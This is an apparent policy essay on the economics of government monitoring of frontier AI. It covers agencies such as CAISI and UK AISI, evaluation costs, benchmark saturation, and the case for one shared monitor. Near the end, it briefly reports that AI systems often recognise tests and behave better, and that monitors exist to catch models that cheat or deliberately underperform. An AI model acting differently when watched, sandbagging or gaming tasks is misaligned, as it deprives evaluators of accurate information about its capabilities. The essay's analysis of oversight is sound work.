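# Economies of Scale in Government Monitoring of AI Development and the Case for Central Capacity

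## What government monitoring of AI development involves

Government monitoring of AI development means collecting information about AI systems and the companies that build them, and keeping that information current. Several governments already do some of this. In the United States, a federal unit tests new models, while California collects reports from the companies that make them. The United Kingdom has a national testing institute, and the European Union supervises general-purpose models from Brussels. There is no settled view on who should do the monitoring, and American lawmakers mostly argue about power, specifically whether states may legislate and whether Washington may stop them. Cost also matters, because testing an advanced model takes specialists, computing power and often the developer's cooperation, and one authority may be paying for what another already has. The case for a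 single central body is strong if the cost stays much the same however many governments use the results, but weaker if monitoring is cheap or if different monitors notice different things.

### Frontier developers, and why there are few of them

The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Because "most capable" is too vague for a law, laws usually define these models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law reproduced in the AI legislation archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large" frontier developer, which has heavier duties, also had more than $500 million in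 revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. The same 10^26 threshold appears in a failed Utah bill and in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Lawmakers care about what a model can do, and they use compute as a proxy for it. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) defended this proxy because more compute tends to produce a more capable model, and because capability tests were still too weak to support a legal definition. It also warned that a specialised model in a field such as biotechnology could be dangerous well below the compute threshold. The threshold will also become outdated as developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of compute. In response, California requires its Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January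 2027, whether to update the state's definitions, taking into account whether someone other than the developer could verify that a model qualifies.

Few companies cross the threshold because crossing it is expensive. Staff of the California Assembly described SB 53 as aimed at developers of "the most powerful and expensive models". In September 2024, McKernon and colleagues judged that only a handful of laboratories could build frontier models, and no existing model had yet reached 10^26 operations. If fifty states, the federal government and several foreign governments all monitored AI development, they would be studying the same few companies and, for the most part, the same models.

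### The 2021 proposal

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) made an early and influential case for governments doing this work themselves. Jess Whittlestone was then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark was at the AI company Anthropic. They wrote that AI kept surprising governments, and that the usual way of learning about it, convening experts now and then, was too slow and haphazard. Their examples (facial recognition, doctored video and recommendation algorithms) now look dated, but the remedy they proposed has held up better.

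Whittlestone and Clark distinguished measurement from monitoring. Measurement means gathering information that reduces uncertainty, such as how accurately a system performs a given task. Monitoring means repeating that measurement over time to detect changes. They used facial recognition as an example. In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades tested commercial systems from several companies and found that their accuracy varied with a person's gender and skin type. The following year the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, examined more than a hundred systems and found large demographic disparities. Both were audits at a single point in time. Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous stream of such results, partly because developers keep updating their products, so a system may fail a standard it met a few months earlier. Monitoring therefore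 requires ongoing funding rather than a one-time payment.

They proposed tracking harms and biases in AI systems already in use, and the pace of research, measured by publication counts and scores on benchmarks (standardised tests that researchers share). They also proposed tracking the inputs to AI progress, above all computing power, because heavy use of it could reveal who was about to build something powerful before it was released. They wanted closer study of particular fields as well. For example, if the use of AI for attacking computer systems was advancing faster than its use for defending them, a government that had tracked both could put money into defence.

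Outside researchers could do part of this under contract, but Whittlestone and Clark wanted to keep the core within government, namely the choice of objectives and the combined datasets, indexes and search tools. Officials who ran the work would fit it to the decisions ministers faced, could reuse the tools for new questions, and would depend less on outsiders. Government would also gain people who understood the technology and could advise other departments. Whittlestone and Clark feared that companies would otherwise fill the gap by paying for monitoring that suited their commercial interests. Clark worked for a developer, so he was warning about his own industry. They also saw a risk that a government measurement body would produce reports no policymaker needed, so they recommended small pilot projects tied to a specific policy problem.

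Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments test commercially available AI systems, and wrote that governments "would not seek to get privileged access to corporate information" beyond what an ordinary customer receives. They made an exception for security work, which might involve confidential exchanges with industry.

Practice has since gone well beyond that. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a study of the British government's options by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute, recommended that officials ask companies to notify them before starting a large training run. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's model-testing unit, now has a part in the administration's arrangements for testing frontier systems before deployment, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Outsiders cannot easily establish how those arrangements work. The White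 House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary testing framework, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that it had not released the document, the metrics or a starting date.

Which agencies can monitor a model depends partly on whether it has been released. Any state agency can buy a subscription to a released model, but access to an unreleased one requires the developer's consent or a law that compels it. A developer worried about theft has good reason to keep the number of outsiders with access small.

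### Four tasks in one word

"Oversight" in this debate covers at least four jobs: gathering information from developers, testing models, writing rules and enforcing them. Monitoring is the first two. In older industries one agency often does several of these jobs, which may be why people don't distinguish between them here. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story of November 2026, gives car safety as the example. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, analyses what happens to the dummies, publishes the data and sets national safety standards.

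AI has no such agency in the United States, and the bodies that do exist hold different pieces:

- CAISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute and renamed CAISSI by October 2026, evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities, with the voluntary cooperation of their developers.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government and has no regulatory powers of its own.
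- The European Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.
- California's Office of Emergency Services receives safety reports from frontier developers under SB 53.

Monitoring even a single release involves very different jobs. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue has trained a model above the 10^26-operation threshold and plans to release it commercially.

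*Gathering information* starts with company reports. Under SB 53, the company must publish a report by the day it deploys the model, giving the intended uses, the restrictions on use, and summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from using its models internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. To use this information, a government needs the legal power to ask for it, a secure place to keep confidential answers, and staff who can tell a thorough assessment from a thin one. It does not need a laboratory, but nearly all the information it receives is what the company reports about itself.

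*Testing* lets someone else check that account. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the data company Scale AI developed with CAISI and released in October 2026. It contains 600 questions whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon. Experts curated the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 models and reported that they were typically right about half the time, with the best right about 67% of the time. It also reported that models usually answered questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous. The questions have to stay private, because a model trained on them can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

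To test our imaginary release for chemical weapons risks, a tester needs the model, computing power to run it, a set of questions the model has not already seen, and chemists to judge the answers. The catastrophic risks named in SB 53 also include biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control. Each requires different tests and experts.

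*Writing rules* takes another kind of competence. A test may show that the new model answers two-thirds of dual-use chemistry questions correctly, but someone with political authority has to decide whether the public should tolerate that, because more testing can't settle the question. California's legislature made part of that decision when it defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It left companies to set and publish their own thresholds for dangerous capability. McKernon and colleagues wanted to keep information-gathering separate from rule-writing for the time being. Their proposed national registry would have recorded facts about each model without requiring a licence or imposing mandatory standards, because they thought nobody yet understood the risks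 well enough to set standards with confidence.

*Enforcement* begins when the company does not seem to be keeping its promises. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and sets civil penalties for violations. Proving a breach takes investigators, lawyers and evidence. The statute preserves some of that evidence by requiring companies to keep for five years whatever they redact from their published documents. Test results may also be evidence, and an enforcer that cannot run its own tests will have to get results from someone who can.

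### Which level of government

Economists and lawyers use the term "regulatory capacity" for the staff, knowledge, tools, access and legal powers a government needs to oversee an industry competently. A government can have some of these and lack others. CAISI has testers and a working relationship with developers but depends on their voluntary cooperation. California can compel reports, but SB 53 has the Office of Emergency Services receive and review them, which is much less thorough than examining a model.

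Different bodies could therefore carry out the four tasks. A federal unit could test the new model, a state could receive the incident reports, Congress could set the definitions and a state attorney general could go to court. SB 53 already permits California officials to pass incident reports to the federal government. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended a similar division within one country, between a central function that deals directly with developers and national regulators of different industries. It argued that having each regulator separately assess the general-purpose models on which other companies build products "will not be efficient". It wanted the regulators to keep collecting information about use, because a medicines regulator knows how hospitals work with diagnostic tools and a central AI office does not. It is less clear whether this reasoning applies to states, which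 differ more in territory and politics than in subject.

Others would divide the work by type of harm. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, proposed at a Washington panel on 1 December 2026 that the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states remain responsible for children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, replied that he wanted one national standard that companies could follow in all 50 states (Keith, 2026).

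American law decides such disputes largely through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Under floor preemption, Congress sets a minimum that overrides weaker state laws but leaves stronger ones in place. Under ceiling preemption, the federal rule is also the maximum. As introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which amounts to a ceiling in those areas. In November, one of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published an outline that turns the clause into a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

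A floor can be hard to apply because someone has to judge which law is stronger. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raised that question about Trahan's outline. If a state required incident reports within 15 days from every frontier developer, and a federal law required them within three days but only from large developers, each law would be stricter in one respect.

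Preemption also affects the four tasks differently. A ceiling like the one in the original bill would prevent a state from imposing or enforcing new reporting duties. It would probably still allow the state to buy access to a released model and test it, as Whittlestone and Clark envisaged in 2021. But the state could no longer require a company to disclose information that customers cannot see, such as its assessment of the models it uses only in-house.

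## Why monitoring frontier AI is expensive and the expense recurs

A subscription to a released model is the cheapest part of testing it. The tester must also pay for specialists, fresh tasks, computing power and measuring how well humans do on those tasks. Examining a model before its release adds the cost of a secure place to work and an agreement with the developer. A government can pay for some of these things once and use them on every model, but it must pay for others with each release. Better models also make the tests obsolete.

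| Cost | Mostly fixed | Grows with each model | Returns as models improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist staff | A core team for each type of risk | Time spent running tests and reading results | New skills, and replacements for people who leave |
| Building tests | Tasks, grading software, simulated networks | Little | Harder tasks, and repairs to faulty ones |
| Human comparisons | Paying people to attempt the tasks | Studies of how much a particular model helps people | New measurements for new tasks |
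| Computing power | Software for running the tests | Every attempt at every task | Longer attempts at harder tasks |
| Secure facilities | Protected systems and staff vetting | Handling of unreleased models | Repeated security checks |
| Access to models | A legal agreement with each developer | Practical arrangements for each release | Renegotiation, where access is voluntary |

### Building the tests

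British procurement records contain some of the few public prices for this work. Contracts Finder (2025), the government's register of contracts, lists a £590,500 contract for Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, to supply a "cyber range" between January and June 2025. This is a simulated computer network that a person or a model can try to break into. Hack The Box had to specify the network and the tasks, show that each task had a solution, write software to grade the attempts, and measure how humans performed. It could not try the tasks on any AI model that kept logs, presumably because the text might later end up in training data. Less than a month after awarding that contract, the government awarded another with almost the same requirements, for ranges set inside a company network, according to a second notice.

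The Hack The Box contract was worth roughly $750,000 at the exchange rates of the time, about 7% of the $10 million that CAISI, the US testing unit, received for all of fiscal 2026. The contract paid for tests in only one field, cybersecurity, and tests on a simulated company network can't show whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent.

Much of the cost of building tests depends on how many dangers a government wants to watch, rather than how many models it examines. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described a €9.08 million tender for outside help to the European Commission's AI Office, with five of its six lots covering separate types of risk. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gave some of the amounts: €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, €2 million for cyberattacks, and €1.8 million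 for loss of control over AI systems. Under the Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, contractors on each of the five risk lots run workshops to model how the harm might happen, propose risk thresholds and build new evaluation tools.

Governments also buy continuing help. UK AISI sought a long-term partner for research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities (Find Tender, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*). The procurement site Stotles, under the same title, lists the contract at £5 million and names the supplier as Rethink Priorities, a research organisation.

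### Human comparisons

A model's score is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, based its best-known measure, the "time horizon", on this comparison. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, used 558 human attempts at its longer tasks, of which 286 succeeded. METR therefore needed about two attempts for each usable time, and someone had to review recordings of the attempts by hand. The people had about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

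It is much harder to measure how long people take on longer tasks. When METR rebuilt its collection of tasks in January 2026, it had 31 that would take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Each measurement takes an experienced professional at least a full day, and the professional may fail the task.

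Published prices for human comparisons are rare. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, offered each participant in its 4.5-hour mathematics contest, the *FrontierMath competition*, $150 and a share of a $10,000 prize pool. It could count on some people enjoying the challenge, which a government asking chemists to give up a week could not.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of the cost of human labour, which would make a human attempt about thirty times as expensive as a model's. But testers can reuse the human result as a baseline for every later model that tries the same task, so the cost of the human attempt is also mostly fixed.

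Studies of how much a model helps people are an exception. The British government paid RAND Europe, a research institute, £692,955 for "human uplift studies" on cyber threats, according to Contracts Finder. These experiments measure how much an AI model helps attackers of different skill levels. The results apply only to the model the participants used, so a better model calls for a new study.

Even finding people to work without AI is becoming difficult. METR had been running a randomised trial of how much AI speeds up software developers. Its *Progress Report* (2026) called the method "now unreliable" because some developers refused to take part, or kept certain work out of the trial, since they expected AI to speed it up, and so the data left out the developers who gained most.

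### Security and access

A monitor has to protect its secret test questions and any unreleased models it handles. UK AISI hired a firm to try to break into up to 20 of its software applications a year, under a £150,000 contract listed on Find a Tender. This contract is a small part of the cost of security, which also includes vetting staff and, for some weapons tests, handling classified information.

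Getting access to frontier models takes more negotiation than money. UK AISI has access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). There are few frontier developers, so a government needs only a handful of agreements, and each one can cover many models. But every authority that wanted to see unreleased models would need its own set.

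### How tests wear out

Testers call a benchmark saturated when models do so well on it that the scores no longer separate them. FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, became saturated within 14 months. Its hardest part, Tier 4, began with 50 problems, each of which took a professor or postdoctoral mathematician several weeks of research to produce, according to the technology firm Digital Applied (2026). The best model scored about 5% at the launch in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not exactly comparable because the problem set changed, but that change can't account for a rise of that size.

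In January 2026, METR more than doubled the number of long tasks in its collection. Its next progress report described the enlarged collection as "nearly saturated". In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, so the collection could no longer measure the full extent of the model's ability.

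The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen the same thing in its own tests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that in 2023 models could do cyber tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience, and in 2025 they began completing tasks that usually require ten years or more. One of AISI's hardest tests is a cyber range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A model first completed it in April 2026. Testers can still use the range to measure how reliably and cheaply a model completes the attack, but it can no longer show that such an attack is beyond the best models.

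Tests also need repairs. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), about a sixth of the whole set, had faulty test cases that rejected correct solutions. It also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked problems raise them, so an evaluator who doesn't check for both can't know whether a score is too low or too high.

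FrontierMath needed similar work. Expert mathematicians wrote its original 350 problems, but the June 2026 revision corrected 135 of them and removed 12, according to Digital Applied. METR staff removed 15 of their original 170 tasks and updated another 53, mostly because of confusing descriptions, scoring errors or ways for a model to get credit without doing the work. METR said it then had to rerun 14 models on the new collection. A government would have to do the same upkeep, and it would be harder because outsiders cannot find the faults in a secret test.

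*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models the cost of writing a test item as a function C(θ) of the item's difficulty θ. If c_t is the capability of the best models at time t, an item that still challenges them costs about C(c_t). If the second derivative of C is positive, each further step in capability adds more to the cost of a new item than the last one did. Meanwhile, the supply of people who can write such items grows slowly, because it takes years to become an expert. The argument depends on the shape of C, which the paper assumes rather than measures. FrontierMath's history fits the assumption reasonably well, since its hardest problems took weeks to write.

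Unsolved problems are sometimes a cheaper source of difficult questions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures from the hundreds of open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nobody had to write new problems for the benchmark, and no model could have learned the answers because they were unknown. But people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, about two months after the launch, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). As those solutions enter training data, evaluators will have to drop the problems from comparisons of later models.

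### The price of running a test

The cost of running an AI model depends largely on how many tokens (fragments of text) it reads and writes. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined historical prices with benchmark results for models between April 2024 and November 2025. It found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but the price of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18.

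Both can be true because better models tend to do far more work on each question. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement in the score takes a hundred times as much of it, so the best result costs ten times as much as before. Their range for the frontier is wide partly because only five to seven models set a record on each benchmark in their data. Across all models, the average price of a run on SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly flat, though for some models it reached thousands of dollars.

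An agency that checks whether ordinary chatbots still give a familiar kind of bad advice can expect its computing bill to fall, but the bill will probably rise if the agency tests what the newest model can do. This difference matters for how governments divide the work between them.

A cautious monitor also has to let the model work for a long time. In tests published in March 2026, UK AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a cyber task, while its partner Irregular, a security company, allowed them 1,000 steps. The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Under UK AISI's limit, an average attempt cost around $10, and none cost more than $60. At that average, running a hundred tasks with ten attempts each would cost about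 $10,000 per model, which is small compared with a specialist's salary.

Longer tasks cost more to test. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. If 50 million tokens cost up to $60, a billion would cost up to $1,200. Testing one model on fifty tasks of that size, ten times each, could then cost as much as $600,000. Falling token prices would reduce that figure, but using fewer tokens per task can understate what a model can do. For the best cyber models, the institute estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

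Showing that a model can't do something is especially expensive. In the official run of FrontierMath Erdős, each model had $300 and 72 hours for each of the 68 problems, and a full run cost roughly $20,000. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch then retried Astra with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought its total to five solutions, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, so nearly all the money was spent on failed attempts. Without them, Epoch would have missed three of the five solutions. A government testing for weapons knowledge has the same difficulty, since a failed attempt may only mean that the tester gave up too soon.

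Tests of whether AI can do AI research also incur the cost of the experiments the model runs. METR has begun counting that spending along with the model's running costs and human labour, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. In its first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, human participants spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

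### What governments spend

CAISI received a $10 million appropriation in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings this year's total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. While CAISI's appropriation stayed level, METR replaced its task collection and outgrew the new one.

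The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. DSIT reported that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by July 2026. Transformer put its funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. Some of the £66 million pays for research on making AI safer, so testing alone costs less than that. The institute does not own the computing facilities and shares them with other researchers.

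Pay is a particular problem for governments. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said recruiting is hard because the experts who test models could easily earn more in private companies. He wanted talented people to come to government for "tours of duty", FedScoop reported. Short postings may attract people who would never accept a government salary for their whole career. But CAISI would have to keep recruiting and training replacements, and each departing expert would take some knowledge of its secret tests back to industry.

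Congress has started to consider a larger budget. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9363 on 18 June 2026, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). It would write CAISI into law, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) contains these terms:

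- Congress could give CAISI $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, although the law itself would expire five years after enactment.
- CAISI could hire up to 15 experts outside the normal pay rules, at no more than the vice president's salary.
- Developers could volunteer for classified or unclassified evaluations, and CAISI would have no power to make or enforce rules.
- CAISI would need a developer's consent to publish information that the developer had supplied. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the activity it concerned.

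Voluntary access depends partly on the last of these terms. It gives a developer that fears regulation less reason to refuse CAISI, but it would also prevent a state from acting on what the developer revealed.

Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that he offered and then withdrew two amendments, one to provide $100 million a year and one to remove the limit on the number of experts. At the July hearing he repeated that the real need would be "closer to $100 million". At the June session, according to the House Science Committee's record, the committee added work on standards for AI agents and research into how models reach their answers, which would give CAISI more duties without the money to match.

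Neither number is based on an estimate of what the work would cost. Transformer traced the $20 million to a procedural rule under which the House Appropriations Committee caps how much a bill can allot to an agency. Obernolte told colleagues that no one could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. His figure is at least close to what Britain already spends. A few contracts for cyber ranges and human studies, of the size Britain awards, would use up a good part of $20 million.

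### Whether monitoring is getting cheaper

Shared software has already saved evaluators money. METR built its own system for running tests in 2023, then moved to Inspect, which UK AISI develops and provides for free. Evaluators can also share results. *Messier* (2026) is a public collection of test results for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. The evaluations cost about $10,000, and publishing the results is meant to save other researchers from repeating them.

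Researchers are also finding ways to run fewer or shorter tests. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts whether an agent will succeed, so the tester can stop early. On three benchmarks, it greatly reduced the number of steps and tokens while preserving success rates and the ranking of agents. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) used eight benchmarks to study testing agents on fewer tasks. Both methods suit a company that wants to compare dozens of versions of a product. A safety monitor often cares more about the rare success that comes late in a long attempt, which a method that preserves rankings could still miss. UK AISI is trying to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheap ones, but it still listed this as an open question in July 2026.

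AI can also help build and grade tests. For FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI had AI translate 18 of the 68 conjectures into Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, and a Lean program then checked the answers without a human grader. Epoch AI noted that Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who chose the problems, still had to review the translations. Few dangerous capabilities are this easy to check. No program can confirm that a model's instructions for growing a pathogen would work, so someone has to pay biologists to read them.

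Better models also create new work for testers. According to METR, AI systems typically recognise when someone is testing them and behave better as a result. METR is considering highly realistic simulations to get around this, though it doubts whether they will be feasible. It already runs automated monitors to catch models that cheat or deliberately underperform.

Developers publish many test results, which a government can read for almost nothing. But a published score may be well below what the model can do. On TerminalBench, a set of computer tasks, scores kept improving after UK AISI raised the token budget to ten times the usual level for public evaluations. A developer's ownership of a test can also restrict access to it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath and had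 access to nearly all the questions and answers. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else.

By hiring outside evaluators, a government avoids keeping permanent specialists in every field. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio won a contract from CAISI to develop biological threat evaluations and later won similar work from the European Commission (SecureBio, 2026). In the European project, it is part of a group that will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Governments still have to pay for the work and employ staff who can specify a test and judge whether the contractor has done it well. The Commission also required new evaluation tools for its own private use, so it could not simply reuse what CAISI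 had already bought.

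## When one monitor is cheaper than many

If the biological weapons tests that CAISI and the European Commission each bought overlap, one body could have paid for the common part once and given both governments the results. Some of the effects that could make this cheaper than separate testing depend on a single large monitor, while others only require governments to share their findings.

### Where the savings come from

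Economies of scale exist when a producer's average cost falls as it makes more. Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, gives the simple case of a producer that pays a fixed cost F and a further cost c for each unit. Making q units costs F + cq, or F/q + c per unit, so the average cost falls as q grows. A monitor can spread its fixed costs in the same way by examining more models or serving more governments. There are few frontier models, and developers decide how many, so most of the potential savings come from serving more governments.

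Economies of scope arise when one organisation can make two things more cheaply than two organisations can. A monitor that tests models for both hacking and chemical weapons knowledge can use the same secure building and the same agreement with the developer. But combining work can raise costs. In one of Joskow's examples, making amounts q1 and q2 of two products costs q1 + q2 + (q1q2)^(1/3). Doubling both amounts less than doubles the cost, so there are economies of scale. Yet one unit of each costs 3 if a single producer makes both, and a total of 2 if two producers make one each. A monitor might have this problem if the secrecy rules for its weapons work slowed down its ordinary software tests.

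CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and people who have done that many should be quicker to notice a broken test or a suspicious score. This advantage comes from experience rather than size, so a small team can gain it by continuing to run evaluations, and even a large team can lose it if its staff leave.

Governments can also save money by not running the same test on the same model twice. Two authorities could do this by each testing half the models and exchanging results, so the saving doesn't require one large monitor.

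Bargaining power mostly affects what a monitor gets to see. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, so all five major American developers were now giving it early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI said developers often gave it versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. A small state would probably struggle to get such access by asking. But the agreements are voluntary, so they are weak evidence that CAISI could have forced anyone to sign. Developers may simply prefer to deal with one government tester because it saves them staff time.

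### Subadditivity

The economist William Baumol set out the general condition for one producer to be cheapest in 1977. Eli Noam, another economist, quotes his definition of a natural monopoly as an industry in which "multifirm production is more costly than production by a monopoly". The mathematical term for this is subadditivity. If C(Q) is the cost of producing an amount Q, the cost is subadditive at Q when

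C(Q) < C(q1) + C(q2) + … + C(qk)

for every way of dividing Q among two or more producers.

For a single product, economies of scale over the whole range of output guarantee subadditivity, meaning that one producer can supply the output at a lower cost than several. But one producer can still be cheapest after its economies of scale have run out. Joskow shows this with the cost function C = 1 + q², where average cost is lowest at q = 1 and rises after that. At a total output of 1.2, one producer costs 2.44 and two equal producers cost 2.72. At an output of 2, one producer costs 5 and two cost 4. Two producers become cheaper once output passes the square root of 2, or about 1.41. A central monitor could therefore be somewhat larger than the size that minimizes its average cost and still cost less than two smaller ones.

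For one producer of several different things to be cheaper than many, it must also have economies of scope. This applies to an AI monitor because it assesses several dangers. Suppose one authority tested only for cyberattacks and another only for chemical weapons, and each sent the other its findings. If the two kinds of work had nothing in common, the two authorities would cost the same as a single body. A single body saves money by sharing resources between them. Security, software and access agreements look easy to share, but chemists and hacking tasks do not.

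In the textbook definition, costs are subadditive when one producer can do a fixed amount of work for less than several producers could by dividing it. Governments that all test the same models for the same dangers repeat the work instead of dividing it, which costs more and strengthens the case for a single monitor.

### A hypothetical budget

Suppose n authorities all want the same information about m models each year. A monitoring programme has an annual fixed cost F and a cost v for each model. If every authority runs its own programme, the total is n(F + vm). If they share one, the total is F + vm + ns, where s is what each authority spends on using the results. This includes staff who can judge the findings, secure storage, and time spent asking the testers what they meant. Sharing is cheaper when

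s < (n − 1)(F + vm) / n.

Suppose F = $60 million, v = $0.5 million and m = 20. These numbers are invented, but the resulting total of $70 million falls between the real budgets of CAISI and UK AISI. Suppose also that there are four authorities, the federal government and three states.

| Arrangement | Calculation, in $ million | Annual total |
|---|---|---|
| One programme, before sharing | 60 + (20 × 0.5) | $70 million |
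| Four complete programmes | 4 × 70 | $280 million |
| Four programmes testing five models each, before exchanging results | (4 × 60) + (20 × 0.5) | $250 million |
| One programme shared by four, with s = $2 million | 70 + (4 × 2) | $78 million |

Four complete programmes cost $210 million more than one, of which $180 million is repeated fixed costs and only $30 million is repeated tests. Dividing the models among the authorities therefore saves little, because each authority still needs its own specialists, tasks and secure facilities to examine even one model properly. Dividing the dangers among them would save much more, because each authority could then do without most of the specialists.

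With four authorities, sharing is cheaper if s is below $52.5 million. Reading someone else's test results seems unlikely to cost that much. The limit would be $35 million with two authorities and $68.6 million with fifty.

Small states have the most to gain per resident from sharing a monitoring programme. A $70 million programme would cost about 21 cents per resident if it were shared across the United States (about 340 million people). California (about 39 million) would pay about $1.80 per resident to run the same programme alone, and Vermont (about 650,000) would pay about $108. Small states would still pay more per resident under sharing if each state spent the same amount on using the results. At $2 million per state, that would come to about 5 cents for each Californian and $3 for each Vermonter.

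Costs also depend on how long the tests last. Suppose the $60 million includes an average of $10 million a year to replace a $30 million set of tests every three years. If better models wear out the set in one year, replacement costs $30 million a year and F rises to $80 million. One programme then costs $90 million and four cost $360 million. The shorter life is plausible, since FrontierMath lasted 14 months.

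Faster obsolescence therefore strengthens the case for sharing, provided the results arrive quickly, because findings become outdated too. A state that receives a report nine months late may be reading about a model the developer has already replaced.

### Why each state may wait for another to pay

A test result is non-rival, since California can use it without leaving less for Vermont. Sharing the test itself is riskier, because every additional person who holds the secret questions makes a leak more likely, and a leak could spoil the test for everyone.

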